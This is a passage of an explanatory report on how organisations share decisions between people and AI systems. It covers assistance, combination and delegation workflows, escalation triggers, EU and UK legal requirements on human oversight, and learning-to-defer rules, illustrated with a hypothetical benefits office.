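# Combining human judgement with AI decisions: oversight, escalation and accountability

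## How people and AI systems share a decision

Many organisations now use AI systems to share decisions that people used to make alone. Hospitals do this with scans, banks with loan applications and public agencies with welfare claims. Human oversight is the usual safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU institutions' use of personal data, gives a working definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This definition leaves many details open, including whether the person sees every case or only a few.

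A hypothetical benefits office must decide 10,000 housing claims a month. It has too few caseworkers to read every file properly, which is a common problem, so it has bought an AI system that compares each claim form with tax and employment records and outputs "approve" or "refuse" and a confidence figure. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that supplies the system is the provider, and the office, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer.

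One of the 10,000 claims comes from a home carer who declares an income of £900 a month. The tax records show £1,400 because they still include pay from a second job she lost six weeks ago. She qualifies for the money, but the difference makes it look as if she has hidden £500, and the AI's output is "refuse", with 70% confidence.

### One claim, three arrangements

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces most ways of sharing a decision back to three basic workflows: assistance, combination and delegation. The carer's claim fares differently under each workflow.

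Under assistance, a person decides after seeing the AI's output. For example, a caseworker opens the carer's file and sees "refuse, 70%" above the two income figures. He is the reviewer, the person who checks or decides a case that the AI has handled or passed on. If he rings the carer and hears about the lost job, he can approve the claim. Departing from the AI's output in this way is called an override. If he has forty files to clear before lunch, he may well accept the refusal. The decision is formally his in both cases. A radiologist who consults an image-recognition system before writing up a scan works the same way. Nalisnick and colleagues call assistance by far the most popular of the workflows.

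Under combination, the caseworker and the AI judge the claim separately, and a rule merges their results. The caseworker never sees the AI's output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes two simple rules for medical diagnosis that can also be applied to claims. The office could pay only when both results are "approve", which reduces payments to people who do not qualify, or it could pay when either result is "approve", which reduces refusals of people who do. Suppose the caseworker has rung a carer and wants to approve her claim, but the AI's result is "refuse". She gets nothing under the first rule and her money under the second, so whoever chose the rule did more to decide her case than the caseworker did.

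In 2021, Gavin Kerrigan, Padhraic Smyth and Mark Steyvers proposed a finer rule, analysed by Nalisnick and colleagues, that weighs the two judgements. It requires a record of how caseworkers decided past claims for which the right answer later became known. Suppose they approved 90% of the people who qualified and mistakenly approved 20% of those who did not, and the AI's output gives the carer a 30% chance of qualifying. The rule multiplies the AI's probability for each outcome by the matching approval rate, which gives 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 for "qualifies" and 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 for "does not qualify". The caseworker's approval therefore raises her chance to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%, and the office pays. This calculation is valid only if the caseworker and the AI make their mistakes independently. If both relied on the same out-of-date tax record, the rule would count one piece of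 evidence twice.

Under delegation, a rule assigns each claim to either the AI or a person, and whichever receives it decides alone. The condition that sends a claim to a person is called the trigger, and handing the claim over is called escalation. If the trigger is a gap of more than £200 between declared and recorded income, a caseworker decides the carer's claim. If the trigger is AI confidence below 60%, her claim stays with the AI, which refuses it. The ideal rule would send each claim to whichever is more likely to decide it correctly, but the office has to estimate this without knowing the correct decision. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should pass a claim to a person when income records conflict with declared income, much as in the carer's case. It also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still not hand a claim over if nobody has built a mechanism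 for doing so.

Delegation is the only one of the three arrangements that lets the office decide claims without a caseworker handling all 10,000, which largely explains its appeal. An office can also mix the arrangements. When a trigger sends a claim to a caseworker, the AI's recommendation may still be attached, and the arrangement for that claim then becomes assistance.

The weighing rule and the confidence trigger both depend on the AI's confidence figures, so it matters whether those figures are well calibrated. If they are, 80% of the claims to which the AI assigns 80% confidence will turn out to be right. Calibration differs from accuracy. A system that assigns 60% confidence to every claim and is right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help anyone tell which claims are more likely to be right.

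An AI can also be well calibrated overall but not for a particular group. Suppose one in six of the claims it decides with 90% confidence comes from someone with irregular work. If the AI is right on 70% of those claims and 94% of the others, its average accuracy is still 90%. An escalation trigger based on confidence will then miss the people the AI misjudges most.

### In the loop and on the loop

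Much of the public discussion instead uses the phrase "human in the loop", which means different things to different readers because it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the consequential act; and to machine learning, where people's input helps train the model.

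*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test. A person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without them, and on the loop if decisions take effect by default but the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. In the benefits office, staff are in the loop if no letters go out on a day when they are all off sick, and on the loop at best if letters go out as usual.

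Under assistance and combination, a caseworker is in the loop on every claim. Under delegation, a caseworker is in the loop only on escalated claims, though a supervisor may watch a dashboard of refusals and step in. One setting can determine the supervisor's role. She is in the loop if a refusal waits for her signature, and on the loop if it goes out after 48 hours unless she vetoes it.

A person can be in the loop without overseeing the system, as when a caseworker has to click "confirm" on every claim and does so without looking. Baum and Laux see this gap in EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which, naturally read, requires a person in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which on their account means someone on the loop who is prepared and able to intervene.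 They conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. The EDPS defines oversight more broadly, so a reviewer who checks each output before it takes effect can count, if the check is genuine.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person over the loop, who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under heavy volume it turns into rubber-stamping. Someone who reviews monthly totals can cover any number of claims but will learn of a problem with an individual claim late, if at all. The paper recommends combining these positions according to the stakes, with approval in advance kept for large sums or vulnerable people.

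All this assumes a system that gives one answer and stops, whereas an AI agent takes a series of actions through software tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials, describes agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals. An agent in the benefits office might ask the carer's former employer for a payslip, correct her income record, schedule a payment and write to her landlord. If a caseworker had to approve every step, the agent might save him little or no time.

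The document's companion report on agents therefore favours requiring human approval at defined points. It cites a Singapore government framework with four kinds of trigger for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries the user has set. Under this framework, an agent might correct a record unsupervised, since the office can change it back. But a person would need to approve a letter telling a landlord that the rent will not be paid, because the letter is harder to take back.

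### Better than whom?

Sharing a decision between a human and an AI can make it more accurate in two senses. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, gives the standard definitions. Augmentation means that the human and AI together outperform the human alone. Synergy, which many papers call "complementarity", means that they outperform both the human alone and the AI alone.

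In an invented example, caseworkers alone decide 84% of claims correctly, the AI alone 90%, and caseworkers who see the AI's output 87%. Seeing the output makes the caseworkers more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone.

| Who decides | Right | Errors in 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 84% | 1,600 |
| AI alone | 90% | 1,000 |
| Caseworkers with the AI's output | 87% | 1,300 |

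The office has achieved augmentation but not synergy. It made 300 fewer errors than before it bought the system, but would have made another 300 fewer if it had sent out the AI's decisions unread.

The overrides explain the shortfall. Suppose caseworkers overrode the AI on 1,100 claims, correcting an error on 400 and replacing a correct decision with a wrong one on the other 700. The AI's 1,000 errors would fall by 400 and rise by 700, to 1,300. Campagner and colleagues call the first kind of override "corrective" and the second "detrimental". For any yes-or-no decision, the pair beats the AI only if corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones. When the AI alone is more accurate than the caseworkers alone, as here, meeting that condition is enough for synergy. The condition is still hard to meet, because an AI that is right nine times in ten makes nine correct decisions that an override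 could spoil for every error that one could fix.

The right comparison depends on what the office is free to do. If the law requires a person to decide every claim, the alternative is caseworkers alone, and augmentation is worth having. If the office could let the AI decide, caseworkers and the AI together need to be right more than 90% of the time. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes an office makes. An AI that is right more often overall might still refuse more people who qualify than the caseworkers do. Campagner and colleagues restate a stricter standard from the psychologist Paul Meehl, which requires the AI to be better both at recognising cases that meet the test and at rejecting those that do not.

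### Governance, auditability and escalation

Governance covers who may decide cases, who may stop the system and who may change it. Different people can hold these powers. Suppose the provider updates the model in March and the system starts refusing far more carers than before. A caseworker who notices the pattern can override the refusals in his own cases, but the head of service has the power to suspend automated refusals, and only the provider can retrain the model.

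According to the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, people should be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as halt them. The report assigns reversal to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the company that hosts the system, or both. The benefits office likewise has to make someone responsible for tracing the refusal letters that went out in March.

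A decision is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct and test what happened. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes an audit, which is the independent examination itself, from auditability, which consists of the features of the system and the processes around it that make an examination possible. An auditor who looks into the March refusals in November needs a decision record for each claim that shows what the AI produced, what the reviewer saw and did, and what followed. She also needs the version of the model, or she cannot rerun the carer's claim to find out whether February's model would have refused it.

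So far, escalation has meant passing a claim to a caseworker. It also covers passing an incident to someone with more authority, as when the caseworker takes the March pattern to the head of service.

An office that builds only one of escalation, governance and records will gain little from it. Escalation without governance sends the carer's claim to a caseworker who has no authority to overturn the refusal. Even with governance in place, the head of service needs records to tell whether her caseworkers check anything before they sign. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists traceable records as a condition of accountability, alongside identifiable actors, a way to question them and the possibility of consequences.

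An office that keeps complete records but has no escalation signal will find errors months late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a person watching an AI agent needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, while later review needs a record of actions. Escalation also depends on records, because the office cannot know what its triggers miss unless people check a sample of the claims that no trigger caught. The EDPS points out that such checks are retrospective, so the harm may already have happened by the time anyone finds the error.

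### Four positions, five questions

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what the main safeguard should be. Some would rely on human reviewers, who should have the final say on important decisions and the authority and time to use it. Others would rely on the rule that routes cases, which should send each one to whichever of the AI and the person is more likely to decide it correctly. A third group would rely on the organisation, through audits, sampling and clear responsibility, because they expect individual reviewers to fail in predictable ways. A fourth would let the AI decide alone wherever it is more accurate, because they expect reviewers who override it to introduce more errors than they correct.

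They part on five questions, all of them at least partly open to evidence:

1. Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two? If they seldom do, giving a reviewer the final say costs accuracy, and its defenders need some other reason for it.
2. Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes? The first position needs them to, and the third expects that they often will not.
3. Do the right cases reach a person? A routing rule protects the carer only if its trigger picks out claims like hers.
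4. Can records and audits show whether human review works? If they cannot, an organisation has no way of knowing whether its safeguard exists outside the policy document.
5. Who answers for it when a shared decision fails? A reviewer with the final say may take the blame for a system he had no power to change, and if the AI decided alone, the office and the provider are left to argue over it.

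## The case for giving a person the final say

Defenders of human review hold that nobody should lose a benefit, a job or a course of treatment unless someone with the power to decide otherwise has looked at the case, or will do so on request. In its strongest form, this view rests on four arguments, none of which requires people to be more accurate than AI systems on average. A reviewer may know facts that the system lacks, somebody has to deal with cases that nobody foresaw, the affected person deserves a hearing, and somebody must answer for the result. People often group these arguments together as "keeping a human in the loop", but they call for reviewers with different powers, acting at different times.

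### Facts the system lacks

However much the AI is improved, it won't know that the carer has lost her second job, but a caseworker can find out with one phone call. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this situational correction in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law places people in automated decisions. Their example is software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion will be available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or in a clinic that has no blood. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate.

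Reviewers can also catch obvious errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement at any stage. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

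Some of the gap between 93% and 44% may exist because staff handled cases in which fraud was more likely to begin with, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what reviewers add. A 44% rate of wrongful accusations is also too high to be a good argument for human review.

The argument from missing facts also depends on the reviewer being able to learn something the AI doesn't know. A caseworker who has four minutes per file and looks at the same two income figures as the AI can offer only a second opinion on the same evidence. Crootof and colleagues warn against adjusting too often. Every claimant's circumstances are unusual in some respect, but a reviewer who adjusts every output for that reason will lose the benefit of treating like cases alike, along with any accuracy advantage the AI had.

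### Cases nobody foresaw

An unforeseen event can lead the AI to decide hundreds of claims wrongly at once, whereas a missing fact affects only one. Suppose a payroll company goes bankrupt and stops sending updates, so the tax records still show 600 redundant workers on full wages. The AI refuses all their claims with high confidence because the records look complete and consistent. A caseworker who has read about the job losses in the local paper would know that the records are wrong.

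The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla in autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. The EDPS attributes the failure to conditions underrepresented in the training data. It regards human judgement as essential in such situations, provided the operator has enough time to react and a helpful interface.

Crootof and colleagues call this a resilience role. The person is there to take over when the system breaks down, or to shut it off. But people whose job is to step in rarely get much practice. Their skills fade, they come to trust the machine too much, and they may be absent when they are needed.

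Pilots are the standard example of people who can step in when automation fails, and the Boeing 737 Max shows how an organisation can undermine them. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the automated flight-control system had a design flaw and that the training materials didn't adequately explain the system. If the benefits office wants a caseworker to notice the payroll collapse and halt the refusals, it has to teach him how its system works and give him a way to stop it.

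### A hearing for the person affected

Even if the AI was right to refuse the carer, she might still feel wronged if nobody had listened to her. Some European lawyers treat this as a matter of dignity. In their view, deciding something important about a person from her records alone treats her as a "data shadow", a phrase Crootof and colleagues take from the legal scholar Lee Bygrave.

They distinguish a strong version of this claim, that a human decision is more humane simply because a human made it, from a weaker and more palatable one. On the weaker version, the human matters because he listens to the carer's account, explains the refusal and can change it. Another legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, calls the strong version "neo-Luddite". The weaker version is easier to defend and also easier to check, since an office can find out whether its caseworkers listen and whether what they hear ever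 changes a decision.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give empathy as another reason for a hearing. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that he is looking after his siblings and extends his deadlines. An automated marking system might apply the same standard to everyone and get every mark right, yet still treat this student unfairly.

There is some evidence that people care whether a person makes the decision. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, found that the more AI was involved in a legal decision, the less legitimate people thought it. But the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision. The finding is also about perceived legitimacy, which an organisation can gain easily by having a sympathetic person present a decision he had no part in.

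The office could respect a right to a hearing without having a person review every case in advance, by letting the AI decide and offering a hearing to anyone who asks for one. That would address much of the argument, at least for people who read their letters and have the energy to object.

### Somebody to answer for it

An AI system cannot compensate the carer, and fear of a penalty won't make it more careful. Corrêa and colleagues point out that liability depends on both repairing harm and deterring people from causing it, so the law needs a person or an organisation to hold to account. Naming a reviewer is one way to provide such a person.

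Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility, but only if he has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without them, he is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system that other people designed and bought. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), an analysis of how human oversight fails, also warns against "scapegoating" people for failures that were often out of their control.

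### One reviewer, several jobs

These arguments overlap with the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues say a person can play in an automated decision. Some of these roles are legitimate but have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a process down or helping customers deal with a computer. Others are purposes that organisations seldom admit to: preserving jobs, absorbing blame, or showing that somebody did something about the risks of automation.

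The list matters because a design that suits one purpose can defeat another. In the benefits office, the conflicts might look like this:

| Purpose | What the caseworker needs | A design that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Evidence the AI lacks and power to change the result | He sees only the AI's inputs |
| Act as a backstop | Practice and a way to stop the system | He handles a live claim twice a year |
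| Explain the decision | Insight into how the AI reached it | He sees "refuse, 70%" and nothing else |
| Hear the claimant | Time to listen and power to act on what he hears | He has forty files to clear before lunch |
| Answer for the result | Power, information, judgement and time | His name goes on letters he cannot change |
| Slow the process down | A real pause before decisions take effect | One click approves a whole batch |

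No single job description fits every row of the table. Keeping the AI's output from the caseworker, as combination does, may help with errors, but it leaves him unable to tell the carer why the AI wanted to refuse her. Crootof and colleagues observe that explaining a decision requires insight into the system but no power to change the result. A person needs that power to correct errors. Someone with only the insight is like the clerk in their Department of Motor Vehicles example, who says "that's all the computer will let me do" in response to every complaint.

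Professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to argue that they are needed to catch mistakes. They may be right, but if the worry is mistakes, a regulator could demand a better algorithm instead. A law that requires a person to have the final say should therefore state what that person is there to do.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes fairly close for high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties. On the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the current text, the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues, commenting on the 2021 draft, read that aim as a mixture of correcting errors and protecting dignity. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers to do five things:

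- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

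The provider has to make all this possible "as appropriate and proportionate". The list does not require anyone to look at the carer's claim before the refusal goes out.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

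The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove the check where a false match does most damage. Article 26 still bars police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match made after the event from recorded material.

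Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority may be the hardest of these to supply. The EDPS recalls that in 2020 the UK exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so its members' expertise could not change the grades.

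Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise the work as they see fit and sets no limit on how many files an overseer may have to clear in an hour. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for having no provisions on the duration of oversight or on oversight by the organisation as a whole. It is also unsettled how an inspector would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works, and an office could easily pass a checklist but fail an experiment.

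None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises as fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services
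- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation
- **2 August 2030** at the latest for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities meant to enforce them. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged system from 2027 without ever having to meet Article 14, while a public benefits office using such a system would have to comply by August 2030.

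The Omnibus also softened a separate, general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires trained overseers.

### When a score is the decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The National Law Review lists consent and necessity for a contract among the exceptions, and national law can create others. Even when an exception applies, the person can generally demand human intervention. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review.

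Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it might seem that adding a person is enough to avoid it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes the figure to lenders, one of which had refused a loan to the claimant, OQ.

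SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused OQ. Had the court agreed, OQ would have had no remedy under Article 22. The article would not have applied to SCHUFA, which only produced a number, and the lender could have avoided it by pointing to an employee who looked at the number and said no. The court held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which, as Michalsons explains, had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

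The judgment makes the behaviour of reviewers legally important. Suppose an outside company sends the benefits office a score for each claim, and caseworkers follow it 99 times in 100. On the court's reasoning, the score may be the decision, even if the office's procedures require human judgement. But the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because careful reviewers will also agree with a system that is nearly always right. The EDPS suggests a cautious approach, in which deployers treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

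### The British and Californian tests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote a version of this idea into UK law when it replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A caseworker clicking "confirm" without looking at the case would presumably not count as meaningful involvement.

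The same Act made solely automated decisions easier to use. Unless a decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation may automate it if the law's safeguards are in place. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The carer could therefore get an automated refusal before any person was involved. This fits the argument for a hearing much better than the argument from missing facts, because the caseworker learns about the lost job only if the carer complains.

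Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether the care is necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The European texts do not specify what evidence the reviewer must consider.

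In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Separate privacy regulations cover dismissals by larger businesses, which must comply from January 2027. They allow automated dismissals but impose duties such as advance notice when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid those duties through human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These criteria are easier to apply than the word "meaningful", but they don't specify how long the person must spend on each case.

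### If reviewers do not improve accuracy

Human review might make decisions no more accurate, or slightly less accurate, as in the invented office where errors rose from 1,000 to 1,300. This would most weaken the argument from missing facts, which depends on review getting more decisions right. Part of that argument could still hold. Caseworkers might correct many decisions based on out-of-date records but introduce as many errors into routine claims, so overall accuracy would not improve. It would then be sensible to send them only the claims where a phone call might turn up something new, though a person would no longer have the final say on every claim.

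Trial results do less to weaken the argument from unforeseen cases, because a trial over six ordinary months contains no payroll collapse. But that argument only requires someone who knows the system well, watches the overall pattern and can stop the system, without reading every file. Even this job needs careful design, because Crootof and colleagues count sustained vigilance among the things people are known to be bad at.

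The need for someone to answer for the decisions also remains, but it makes little sense to blame the caseworker if he can't improve them. The head of service who chose the system is a better person to ask. Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies whom Crootof and colleagues cite, fears that requiring a reviewer can legitimise a faulty system without fixing its basic problems.

The argument that people are owed a hearing is the strongest, because it does not depend on accuracy. But if human review adds 300 errors in 10,000 claims, some people get the wrong decision so that everyone can have a person decide their claim, a trade-off that Crootof and colleagues call "debatably worthwhile". If hearings were held only on request, 500 of them would add just 15 errors at the same rate. They might well remove some errors, since people who appeal are more likely than most to have something to tell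 the caseworker.

Defenders of prior review can reply that appeals take time. A hearing in three months is little use to a carer whose rent is due on Friday, and Michigan's unread questionnaires show how many people a system can harm before they know there is anything to contest. This seems right for refusals that do quick and lasting damage, and a person should review those before they take effect, even if that makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. It is a much weaker reason to have someone sign off the thousands of claims that the AI would approve.

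## The case for sending each decision to whoever is more likely to get it right

The benefits office has limited caseworker hours, and a caseworker who spends time signing off easy approvals has less time for claims like the carer's. Supporters of delegation conclude that nobody needs the final say on every decision. They would use a rule to send caseworkers the claims they are more likely than the AI to decide correctly, and leave the rest to the AI. The rule is then the main safeguard, so most of the effort should go into designing and testing it.

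The argument assumes that people and AI systems make different mistakes, and that the office can predict, at least roughly, which mistakes each will make. If caseworkers and the AI got the same claims wrong, moving claims between them would not reduce errors. If their mistakes differed but followed no detectable pattern, a good rule for assigning claims would exist, but the office could not find it.

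### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The oldest rule of this kind takes no account of the person who receives the case. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. Chow studied character-recognition systems that could decline to read a character, and how their error rate fell as they declined more often. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe the framework that grew out of this work, in which every handover has the same cost, c, which can be read as a fraction of the cost of an error. A system that answers with confidence p has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so it should answer when p is at least 1 − c and otherwise pass the case on.

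If a caseworker's time costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision, c is 0.1 and the AI should decide only the claims where its confidence is at least 90%. An office with a fixed number of caseworkers may prefer to work out what share of claims they can handle, then send them the claims with the lowest AI confidence.

Chow's rule makes sense if whoever receives the hard cases is equally reliable on all of them, which people rarely are. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine an AI that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse than the AI at recognising them, the patient would do better with the AI's uncertain answer. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the AI should hand over more cases than it would based on its uncertainty alone.

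Madras and colleagues therefore replaced Chow's fixed cost with the person's expected error on the particular case, and called the method learning to defer. They prove that it reduces to the older method if the person's expected error is the same on every case. Mozannar and Sontag later worked out the best possible rule when all errors count equally. The AI should defer, meaning hand the case over, when

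P(person is right on this case) > P(AI is right on this case).

An AI that is 60% confident should thus decide a claim itself if a caseworker would get it right only half the time. If the AI is 95% confident but a caseworker would be right 99 times in 100, it should pass the claim to the caseworker.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the benefits office has checked a large sample of past claims and knows how often the AI and the caseworkers were right at each level of AI confidence. The figures below are invented, and they show both as more accurate than the earlier figures did.

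| AI's confidence | Claims | AI right | Caseworkers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,000 | 6,860 | 6,300 (90%) |
| 85% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,760 (88%) |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 850 (85%) |
| All claims | 10,000 | 9,160 (91.6%) | 8,910 (89.1%) |

The rule leaves the 7,000 high-confidence claims to the AI and sends the other 3,000 to caseworkers. That gives 6,860 + 1,760 + 850 = 9,470 correct decisions, or 94.7%. Errors fall from 840 with the AI alone to 530, which is synergy, even though the caseworkers are less accurate than the AI overall and neither has improved.

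Most of the improvement comes from the claims with 60% confidence, where caseworkers prevent a net 250 errors. They prevent only 60 on the claims with 85% confidence, although there are twice as many. If the office can do only 1,000 reviews, they should all go to the 60% group. That gives 94.1% accuracy and about four-fifths of the benefit for a third of the reviews.

With these numbers, Chow's rule would do equally well, because a 90% threshold selects the same 3,000 claims. The two methods give different results when caseworkers' accuracy varies among claims with the same AI confidence. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims with 60% AI confidence come from self-employed people with complicated accounts. Caseworkers decide only 45% of these correctly and 95% of the other 800, while the AI is right on 60% of both kinds. Chow's rule still sends all 1,000 to caseworkers. Learning to defer keeps the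 200 with the AI, which gets 120 of them right, while caseworkers would have got 90 right. The overall score rises to 95%, with 200 fewer reviews.

The self-employed claimants may find this hard to accept. Their claims are decided without a caseworker by a system that is wrong four times in ten, because a caseworker would be wrong more often. The office might do better to teach its caseworkers to read business accounts, but the rule doesn't account for that option because it is based on the current abilities of the system and the caseworkers.

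Madras and colleagues tested a similar situation, using records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. They simulated the human decision-maker with a second model and gave it information that the AI lacked. They then made it unreliable on younger defendants by reversing its predictions with 30% probability, which left it less accurate overall than the AI. The best deferring systems still beat both the AI and the simulated human by passing more of the older defendants to the human. Systems that considered only the AI's uncertainty did not manage this. However, the test favoured deferral because the extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. That reveals the answer for everyone who did, and no real judge has comparable information.

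### When a review is worth its cost

The calculation so far treats reviews as free until the caseworkers run out of time. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an added cost of asking the person, which may vary from case to case. In money terms, the office should escalate a claim when

(p_person − p_AI) × loss from an error > cost of a review,

where p_person and p_AI are the probabilities that each would decide it correctly. Suppose a review costs £20. The table shows how much damage the average review prevents if a wrong decision does £500 or £5,000 of harm.

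| AI's confidence | Change in accuracy | Benefit at £500 | Benefit at £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −8 points | −£40 | −£400 |
| 85% | +3 points | £15 | £150 |
| 60% | +25 points | £125 | £1,250 |

When an error costs £500, only the claims with 60% confidence justify a £20 review. Claims with 85% confidence also justify one once an error costs more than about £667, so they would be reviewed at £5,000. No loss, however large, justifies sending claims with 98% confidence to caseworkers, because the caseworkers would add errors.

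With the same accuracy, the office could therefore justify 1,000 reviews a month or 3,000, depending on a figure somebody has to choose. If the office counts only its own money, wrongly refusing the carer costs it nothing until she appeals. If it counts her rent arrears and the risk of eviction, £5,000 may be too low. It can also set a higher loss for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments, since Mozannar and Sontag's general version lets the loss depend on the case, the right answer and the decision.

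This rule partly meets the demand that a person review damaging refusals before they take effect. Setting a high loss for wrongful refusals will send more refusals to caseworkers, but only where caseworkers are more accurate than the AI. The rule gives no weight to being heard, so an office that believes people are owed a hearing has to provide one separately.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

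To build its rule, the office could train one model to predict the right decision and another to predict whether a caseworker would make it, then compare the two models' confidence on each new claim. Mozannar and Sontag use one model for both jobs. Besides "approve" and "refuse", the model has a third output, "defer", and the three scores always add up to 1.

Each training example contains a past claim as the AI would see it, the decision that turned out to be right, and the decision a caseworker made. If the caseworker was wrong, training penalises the model by

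−log(score of the right answer).

If he was right, the penalty is

−log(score of the right answer) − log(score of "defer").

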